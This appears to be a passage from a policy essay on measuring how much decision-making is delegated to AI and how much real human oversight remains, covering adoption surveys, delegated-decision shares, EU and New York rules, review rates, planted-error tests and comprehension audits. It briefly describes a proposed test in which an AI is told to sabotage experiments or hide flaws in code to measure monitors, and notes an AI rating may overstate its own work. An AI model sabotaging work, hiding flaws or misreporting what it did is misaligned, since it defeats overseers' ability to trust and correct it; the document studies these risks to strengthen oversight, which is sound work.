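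The flow limit had several advantages as a proxy. The law professor Dave Owen argued in *An Important Stormwater Case* (2013) that scientists often know better how much runoff a stream can bear than how much of each pollutant. Engineers and planners already work with runoff because it causes floods, so they could have acted on the limit. Owen suspected that some of its opponents would have preferred something more obscure and less consequential. But the agency lost because of the wording of its statute. Similarly, an agency whose statute lets it forbid unfair decisions may have no power to cap the share of decisions that AI makes, even if that share is closely correlated with unfairness.

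### The adoption rate

The most obvious candidate is the adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that use AI. Statisticians already collect it, and there is interest in such figures. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, gathers indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society as possible signs of gradual disempowerment.

In early May 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Other surveys produce very different figures. Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compared the Census survey with two others from late 2025: the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers senior executives. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*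 (2026), adds a figure that weights firms' Census answers by their number of employees.

| Survey, late 2025 | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | Firms using AI, with large firms counting for more | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for their work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Firms using AI, with large firms counting for more | 78% |

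Part of the spread comes from whether a survey counts all firms equally or weights them by number of employees. If nine firms have two employees each and a tenth has 182, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms have adopted it but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that has. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms and employ 56 percent of the workers. Allen thinks differences in the samples and in what each survey counts probably explain most of the variation. But weighting alone raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent, less than a quarter of the way to 78.

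The wording of a survey question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Reported adoption in professional services rose by 10.6 percentage points between the old series and the new. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, from about 5 percent to about 12. If a law had capped adoption in manufacturing at 10 percent, the change in wording would have put the industry over the cap.

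These discrepancies arose when nobody had much to gain from a particular answer. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI, and earlier surveys had found employees using it without their managers' knowledge or approval. Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI so that they look efficient. A cap would reverse that pressure, and a firm could be counted as a non-user by leaving its staff to use AI on their own accounts.

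It is also hard to see who could change the rate sensibly. A legislature could hold it down only by barring some firms from using AI while letting the rest use as much as they liked.

The fit is worse still, because a firm counts as an adopter however much it lets AI decide. The insurance office that shrank from twelve people to five became an adopter in its first year, when AI began drafting letters. Its answer to the Census Bureau stayed the same through every later step, including when AI started issuing decisions. Surveys of how often people use AI add some detail. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers had used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week. But frequency of use doesn't measure how much AI decides either. Someone who lets AI choose whom to dismiss may consult it only once a month, less often than someone who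 uses it daily to tidy up her prose and makes every decision herself.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, takes the objection further by arguing that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters. Many people will see only that AI is doing a lot of valuable work for them. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results, which is more like curating. If the artist also used AI, both would count as adopters. So would two programmers who have AI write all their code, even if one can predict how the program will behave and the other just passes it on.

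The post suggests keeping the adoption figures but also interviewing people who use AI, asking them whether they feel disempowered, and finding out how well they can predict what the system will do. It also suggests sending overseers cases they ought to flag, a version of the seeded-error test. One reply warned that this last check would miss failures of the institution around the overseer, such as a firm that ignores a correctly flagged problem because it fears liability. The objection is strong, and it counts against every measure of how much people use AI, including much finer ones than the adoption rate.

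The adoption rate is still useful for deciding where to look. Businesses have become fairly good at predicting it. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent reported using it, according to TechInformed, a trade publication reporting on research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The rate also varies widely by industry. In May 2026, about 40 percent of businesses in the information sector and 34 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, so a regulator with a small staff would do better to start counting AI's decisions at banks and insurers than at shops.

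## Counting the share of decisions delegated to AI

The delegated share, the fraction of decisions that AI makes, is closer to what people fear than the adoption rate is. To calculate it, someone has to choose what counts as one decision, how much weight to give each decision, and how much AI must contribute before a decision counts as delegated. Any of these choices can completely change the result.

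### One bank, two shares

A hypothetical bank makes 10,000 decisions a month. AI settles 9,900 disputes over $10 card payments, and people decide on 100 business loans of $1 million each. If every decision counts equally, the bank has delegated 99 percent of its decisions to AI. If decisions are weighted by the money at stake, it has delegated $99,000 out of roughly $100.1 million, or about 0.1 percent.

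Both figures come from the same formula. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if AI made decision *i* and 0 if a person did, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that decision. The delegated share is Σ*wᵢdᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. The plain count sets every weight to 1, and the other figure sets each weight to the decision's dollar amount. Now suppose a second bank with the same business instead leaves the card disputes to its staff and the loans to AI.

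| | What AI settles | Share by number | Share by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 9,900 card disputes | 99% | 0.1% |
| Second bank | 100 business loans | 1% | 99.9% |

Capping AI at 40 percent of decisions, counted by number, would stop the first bank but let the second hand over its entire loan book.

Most organisations probably start out like the first bank. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed its own employees and found that engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. A share by number therefore rises early, while little is at stake, and can barely rise when the important decisions are delegated later. If the first bank let AI decide on loans as well, its share by number would go from 99 to 100 percent.

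Weighting decisions by the money involved is convenient but crude, since a $2,000 overdraft may matter more to a family than $1 million does to a property company. If the bank instead publishes a separate share for each class of decision (100 percent of card disputes and none of the business loans), it doesn't have to decide how many disputes are worth one loan.

It is also unclear where one decision ends and the next begins. If the bank's credit committee sets a minimum score and software rejects everyone below it, people have made one decision and the software has made thousands, though it had no discretion in any of them. If AI is allowed to change the minimum score, one delegated decision can affect the outcome for all those applicants. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it studied Claude Code, its programming tool, and it looked separately at the decisions and the actions people delegate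 to Claude. If a programmer makes both of the important choices about a design and leaves 200 actions to the AI, the delegated share is 99 percent when every step is counted and zero when only the important choices are.

### Degrees of delegation

So far *dᵢ* has been either 0 or 1, but AI often does part of the work. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a scale from 0 to 5 for this. To learn how close AI is to doing AI research itself, Epoch AI rated more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, such as monitoring a training run. It made its own list of tasks because O*NET, the American database of occupations that economists use for such questions, describes a computer scientist's work too vaguely. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an insurance claim for a damaged roof.

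| Rating | AI's part in the task | The same degree in a roof claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | The assessor works alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text | AI tidies up her letter |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI measures the roof from photographs |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | AI drafts the damage report and she decides what to pay |
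| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI works out the payment and she approves it |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI pays the customer |

Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research and development, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results for August 2026 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The company's delegated share was therefore zero, about 26 percent or more than 90 percent, depending on the lowest rating that counts as delegation.

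The middle figure, though the most tempting to use, doesn't show who decides, because "leads" describes only who does the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition does not require the supervising person to understand what she approves. A case gets a 4 whether she understands the work and sometimes refuses it or approves whatever arrives, but AI has made the decision only in the second case.

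A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months also does not necessarily mean that AI did 26 times as much. A task starts to count when it moves from 3 to 4, so a modest improvement across many tasks already near that threshold can produce a large jump in the share.

According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Using Claude makes the exercise easy to repeat every month, and a model can read far more records than a human panel could. But a Claude model may make the same mistakes as the Claude model whose work it is rating. If Claude overestimates how much of a task it has completed, for example, another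 Claude reading the records may well do the same. Having a panel of engineers rate a random sample of the tasks would show how large that error is.

The list of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and notes that the work could be divided more finely or more coarsely. Suppose a laboratory lists four tasks of equal size and AI leads one of them, or 25 percent. If someone splits that task into three, AI leads three of six tasks, or 50 percent, though the work has not changed. Weighting tasks by the hours they take would prevent this, but the hours change as AI takes over. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. A list drawn from human work would miss that progress.

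Lines of code are easier to count and give much higher figures. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80 percent, and Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least three quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that such shares can mislead because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. If engineers still write 1,000 lines a week and have AI add 4,000 lines of throwaway tests, AI's share is 80 percent even though the engineers have delegated none of their earlier work. A reader of the blog objected more broadly that any "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes which work a company does.

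Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor figures like these. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has already published one outside examination, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, rather than the share that AI leads. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *When AI Builds AI*, an earlier report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.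 A regulator could not enforce a limit if it had to rely on such releases.

### The count that Europe already keeps

Counting is easier when a law makes firms record each decision as they take it. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms. When a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons, and all but the smallest must also send a copy to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began submitting copies in September 2023. The database holds billions of statements, which probably makes it the largest count of delegated decisions.

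Each statement has two fields on automation. In one, the platform states whether it detected the content by automated means. In the other, it classifies the decision as fully, partially or not automated. Having separate fields helps distinguish software that flags a suspicious post for a moderator to judge from software that deletes the post. However, "automated" covers simple lists of banned words as well as modern AI models, so the share of automated decisions is not the share made by AI.

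The database also leaves out decisions to leave a post up, which are the most common kind. Suppose a platform's software screens a million posts. It removes 200 by itself and refers 1,000 to moderators, who remove 800 of them. The database receives 1,000 statements, of which 20 percent are fully automated. But software settled 999,000 cases, or 99.9 percent, mostly by letting posts through. The law also exempts high-volume deceptive commercial content, such as mass spam, which platforms are likely to remove automatically.

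The combined share across platforms can mislead too, because the busiest platforms dominate it. Suppose one platform makes 900 million decisions and automates 95 percent of them, while another makes 100 million and automates 20 percent. Their combined share is 87.5 percent. If the first platform halves its number of decisions, the combined share falls to about 81 percent, even though neither platform has changed the share it automates. An official watching only the combined share would think that people had taken back some of the decisions.

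Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days with the same companies' transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. X described its decisions as manual in the database but described automated enforcement in its own report, even though no cap gave it a reason to prefer one answer. The platforms fill in the database fields themselves, and this discrepancy came to light only because there was a separate report to check them against.

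### When a person signs

Like the insurers under the regulator's cap, the first bank could comply by having a clerk click to confirm the AI's decisions. If the clerk spent three seconds on each of the bank's 9,900 card disputes, the work would take just over eight hours a month, and the bank's share of decisions made without a human would fall from 99 percent to zero.

European data protection regulators have long had to judge when a decision counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Read literally, "solely" would exempt any decision that a person approved with one click. The regulators' guidance therefore requires meaningful oversight by someone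 with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, ruling in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender took the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender's decision would not have been automated.

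After the ruling, anyone counting delegated decisions has to look beyond who signs each refusal. Each lender can truthfully report that its staff sign every one, even if a single agency's software effectively settles many of them. To detect this, an official would have to compare scores with outcomes across lenders. If staff refuse 98 percent of applicants below a certain score and 3 percent of those above it, the score probably decides most cases. But the lenders might have refused nearly the same applicants on their own judgement, so the comparison can justify a strong suspicion but not prove it.

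Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud and said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the employees had actually done and found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making under Article 22, even though a score alone does not remove a driver from the platform.

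In these rulings, the judges sensibly defined delegation by who had real influence over the outcome. But it took two rounds of litigation to decide that for a handful of accounts. An auditor can apply the judges' questions to a sample of files, asking what the reviewer saw, whether she could have decided otherwise and how long she took, but can't do this for every file in a database of billions.

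In New York City, firms answer such questions for themselves. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law does not apply to an employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true.

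In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This could mean that most employers ignored the law, that few used the tools it covers, or that many used them but judged themselves exempt. Employers have so much discretion that the researchers could not tell which explanation was right, so they use the term "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

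In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which relied mainly on complaints. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A candidate who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain, so a count of violations based on complaints will stay low however widespread the practice is.

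### Asking about the large decisions

One can look closely at a few large decisions instead of classifying millions of small ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies that build AI, two of which are directly relevant to delegation.

One method is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to release a model. For each decision, the people involved tick what AI did, such as drawing up the options they chose from, supplying analysis, drafting the memo, flagging a risk that changed the outcome, or making recommendations they adopted without significant changes. They also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they oversaw it. Companies could attach the survey to the approval forms they already require for major decisions.

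The same questions would work at the first bank, which reported that people decide all its business loans. Suppose the survey shows that staff adopted the AI's recommendation essentially unchanged for 70 of the 100 loans. If those loans count as effectively decided by AI, AI's share of the bank's decisions, weighted by money, rises from 0.1 percent to 70 percent. The survey also detects cases where AI only sets the options, which a tally of final signatures misses.

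Chan and colleagues acknowledge that answers are subjective, that companies must first agree on which decisions count as high-stakes, and that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. A cap would add a stronger motive to understate it. For example, a loan officer could alter one condition in each AI recommendation and tick the box for a significant modification. The answers would also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets but prevent the kind of cross-check by outsiders that exposed the inconsistencies in the European database.

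Their other measure is a permission list, which records the actions AI may take and how much human approval each one needs, if any. At the bank, AI might be free to answer customers and refund up to $50. It might need one person's approval to refuse an overdraft and two people's to make a business loan, and it might not be allowed to change the scoring rules.

Such a list is more practical than a share because engineers can build it into the bank's systems, so that the AI's account cannot issue a loan unless two people also log in. An auditor can then inspect the settings and try a forbidden action, instead of working out from files who made each decision. The list is also set before the AI acts, while a share can only be measured afterwards.

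But a list of permissions doesn't show how often AI uses them. The entry for refunds would be the same whether AI refunded one customer a month or ten thousand. An AI that may run any program on the bank's servers may also be able to change the scoring rules, even if the list prohibits it. Twenty refunds of $50 add up to $1,000, so the list needs limits on totals as well as on single actions. And an approval requirement doesn't ensure careful review, since the clerk who clicks "approve" after three seconds would satisfy it.

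Chan and colleagues recommend both measures as feasible starting points for companies that want to track oversight, and advise interpreting them alongside other measures. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

### What a limit on the share could achieve

An organisation that logs its decisions can calculate the share delegated to AI well enough for one class of decision, such as refused overdrafts or suspended accounts. A single share for a whole bank depends mostly on how the classes are weighted, and a share for a whole country would combine thousands of incompatible definitions. A legislature that wants to limit delegation should therefore name the class of decision in the law.

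Gaming is a more serious problem because it is so easy to add a nominal human reviewer. A broader definition, such as counting decisions that AI "effectively settles", closes the loophole on paper, but someone then has to judge from a sample of files which decisions qualify. The limit would depend on whether reviewers examine cases or only approve them, so it needs a separate measure of their work.

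The share of decisions delegated to AI is a poor proxy for unnoticed errors, as the three insurers showed, and for lost income or dependence on one supplier. It is a much better proxy for the loss of collective influence, but a good one only if the set contains the important decisions and the count includes who drew up the options. A country could let AI settle every card dispute without its citizens losing any noticeable say over their future, whereas delegating a few decisions about policing or the release of a powerful model could reduce that say considerably.

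Any particular level is also hard to justify. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of each such metric would indicate too much risk, and nothing about a delegated share of 40 percent makes it safer than 45 percent. This favours a review trigger over a cap for most classes of decision. Permission lists are the exception, because their limit can be zero. The bank's board could agree to meet if staff adopt AI recommendations unchanged for more than half of its business loans, and could ban AI from changing the rules for scoring applicants.

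## Measuring human oversight capacity

A bank clerk who confirms an AI's decisions on 9,900 card disputes, spending three seconds on each, can reduce the delegated share to zero without adding any oversight. To distinguish her confirmations from real reviews, a regulator has to know how much checking the AI's decisions need, how much the bank's staff could do, and how much they actually do.

Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight demand, oversight capacity and achieved oversight. By oversight they mean understanding a process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI's work for errors. Achieved oversight may be far below capacity, because a company with plenty of able reviewers can still decide that reviewing costs too much. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight, so hiring more reviewers helps close it only if the company has them review the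 work.

AI can reduce the demand for oversight by making fewer mistakes than people did. It can also raise oversight capacity by taking over routine work, which frees people to check, and by leaving detailed logs. Software can watch an AI all day, a level of monitoring that employees would not tolerate. But Chan and colleagues point out that an AI laboratory may use the freed hours to build more capable AI, which then needs more oversight.

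AI can also widen the gap. It produces more work per hour to check, and it may make mistakes that people are not used to spotting. Companies may employ fewer people, and those who stay lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. If AI research speeds up, each decision matters more, because approving the next model could mean approving a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

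Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much cost and delay more oversight is worth. Anyone who sets a limit has to take a position on this by saying what counts as a proper review and which decisions need one.

### How many decisions people can check

If reviewers have *H* hours and a proper review takes *m* minutes, they can check 60*H*/*m* decisions. Suppose AI settles 400 claims a week at the insurer, a proper review takes 20 minutes, and four checkers each have 25 hours a week for it. Demand is about 133 hours, the time needed to check all 400 claims. Capacity is 100 hours, enough for 300 claims. If the manager has the checkers answer the phone for half of that time, achieved oversight is 50 hours, which leaves a gap of about 83 hours between demand and achieved oversight.

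If AI moves on to harder claims that take 30 minutes to review, the same 100 hours cover only 200 claims. If reviews still take 20 minutes and the board decides that checking a random quarter of the claims is enough, 100 hours of review can support 1,200 claims. Both the review time *m* and the share that needs checking are judgements, so a manager can double the firm's calculated capacity by saying that a proper review takes ten minutes instead of 20.

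Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, shows how small *m* can get. Over two months in 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment using a system that let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. All the denials together took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 20,000 hours they would have taken at four minutes each.

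An article on the website of PNHP, an organisation of American doctors, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that nobody could do a good job in that time. Cigna said it had created its separate bulk system to speed up the approval of certain routine claims. A regulator should set *m* by timing reviewers whose accuracy has been checked, not by using a company's targets.

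Headcount is easier to obtain, since personnel departments already have it, but it doesn't show how people spend their time. Chan and colleagues add that headcount may stay high or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable at the steps AI cannot yet do. They suggest using software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen to measure how much time goes into reviewing AI's work. Employees may object on privacy grounds, and the software cannot detect whether someone with a file open for 20 minutes is reading it.

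### What a review rate leaves out

The share of decisions that a person has reviewed is an obvious statistic to regulate. Bodkin and colleagues examined this share in open-source AI projects, whose code and discussions are public. Programmers there propose changes as pull requests, and colleagues can comment on particular lines before the project accepts them. The study covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing code there, with the nine months to June 2026. A pull request counts as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

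By the end of the study period, 17 percent of pull requests carried traces of AI use, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The first two rows below come from the study, and the last two are calculated from its monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
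| Comments per thousand lines, where a person reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The review rate for code without detected AI use held near 80 percent, while comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate, and to 36 percent for AI-assisted code. An official watching only the review rate would have missed this drop, most of which comes from longer pull requests. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, and each contained about two-thirds more lines.

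Comments are only a proxy for attention. Better code gives a reviewer less to criticise, and the study counts lines in automatically generated files that nobody would read. The lower review rate it finds for AI-assisted code also disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers similarly said that when they work with AI, they review fewer pull requests and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do.

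A review rate counts a glance at 600 lines and a careful reading of 60 as one review each. If a law required people to review 80 percent of pull requests, programmers could combine several changes into one pull request and comply with fewer reviews. Anyone who counts reviews should also record how much material each one covered.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers catch errors, which is the purpose of review. An auditor places known errors among the cases and counts how many the reviewers find. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

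Suppose the insurer's checkers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75 percent. If they also found 60 real errors in the same files, there were probably about 80 in total, so they missed about 20. Nobody can count the missed errors directly, and this estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It is also rough, because catching 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 60 to 86 percent.

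Reviewing everything can be a mistake, because the catch rate can fall when checkers hurry. If AI gets 2 percent of its 400 weekly claims wrong, it makes eight errors. In the same total time, the checkers could spend 20 minutes on each of 300 claims and catch 75 percent of the errors in them, or 15 minutes on each of the 400 and catch perhaps half. Reviewing all 400 would then raise the review rate from 75 to 100 percent but lower the average number of errors caught each week from 4.5 to four.

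A checker who rejected every claim would catch every planted error, so the auditor must also count the correct claims that the checker rejects. The manager must not know when a test is coming. The hardest problem is that auditors can plant only errors they have thought of. They can partly solve this by reusing real errors that were discovered late, for instance through customers' complaints.

Chan and colleagues propose a more adversarial test for AI laboratories. Researchers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or hide flaws in code within an isolated copy of the laboratory's systems, then record what percentage of its attempts the oversight system detects. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors and reveals little about what people understand.

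Companies can also wait for real defects to appear. Chan and colleagues suggest sampling AI output, noting who reviewed it and how, and recording which defects turned up later and after how long. This comes closest to measuring the oversight gap itself, but the results arrive late, and a company that stops looking for defects will report fewer of them.

Planted errors may also be good practice. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave students AI-generated code with deliberate bugs, and the students reported that they had practised reading, tracing and repairing programs. About 64 percent agreed that they understood their own code better than code from AI.

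### Asking people to explain the work

Reviewers can catch familiar mistakes in a system they do not understand, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding through comprehension audits, which resemble a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a laboratory trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then question those people in person for perhaps 90 minutes, giving them too little notice to cram. The researchers may use AI to find a file but not to answer questions.

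At least one person present must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and process, but good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field knows too little about that.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a tool scores experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader explains its design well and says that a run that stops early drops out of the ranking. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. Nobody in the room knows whether an unfinished run has ever won. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

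If a team fails, a rule set in advance stops development of the affected work, along with any release that depends on it, until the team shows that it understands what it built. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI laboratories that makes continued development depend on evidence of such understanding.

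Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would.

A single failure in 17 audits is weak evidence that the problem is widespread, because a laboratory where only 5 percent of projects would fail still has a 58 percent chance of at least one failure. If a review trigger required at least three failures, 17 audits would set it off about 84 percent of the time at the worse laboratory and 5 percent of the time at the better one.

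Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature and propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the laboratory's. They admit that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood everything or the audits had missed the gaps.

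Companies can test individuals more cheaply with AI-generated questions about their own work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students program a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Each student then answered up to 12 questions that an AI model had generated from her program. Students with the agent wrote more accurate programs but understood them much less. Knowing how accurate a program was barely improved predictions of how well the student understood it, so a company cannot infer from working software that its staff know how it works. Such questions could cover far more people than oral examinations, although staff could more easily have AI answer them.

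### One supervisor for three taxis

Some rules already tie an activity to the number of people who supervise it. Chinese guidelines let fully autonomous taxis operate with remote safety staff if the local authorities agree, and require at least one such person for every three vehicles, the Global Times reported. The guidelines date from late 2023 and may not be final. CSET translated a trial version into English as *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, and had seen no final version when it published the translation. In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standards for advanced self-driving cars, which apply to the safety systems that carmakers must build and take effect on July 1 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*).

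With a fixed ratio of supervisors to taxis, the number of supervisors grows with the fleet. If each taxi needs help 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a supervisor with three taxis will have two or more needing help at once about 0.7 percent of the time. With ten taxis, that rises to nearly 9 percent. But the taxis may not need help independently. A flooded district or a faulty update could stop them all at once, and then even one supervisor for every three taxis would be too few.

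Air traffic control uses a review trigger instead of a cap. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a threshold number of aircraft for each sector of airspace, and its software alerts managers when forecast traffic exceeds that number. They can then delay flights, reroute them or divide the sector among more controllers.

At the insurer, a checker who has 25 hours a week for checking and spends 20 minutes on each claim can handle 75 claims a week. A rule of one checker for every 75 claims that AI settles weekly would require six checkers for 400 claims and eleven for 800.

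Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not say how well they must understand this. The article also sets no ratio, review time or catch rate. Its only number applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

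Counting the people assigned to oversight is not enough to measure its capacity. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. An inspector should also check whether the remote supervisor can actually stop the taxi.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The workload formula counts an hour of review as equally effective every year. That may be wrong if working with AI erodes the knowledge reviewers need to check it.

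Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the other group, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed for oversight. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

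Scores seemed to depend on how people used AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking for themselves, and from 24 to 39 percent in the other three. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may partly reflect differences between the people. The experiment also shows only that people learned less in one session, not that experienced people lose skills they already have.

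The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may turn into cancer. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

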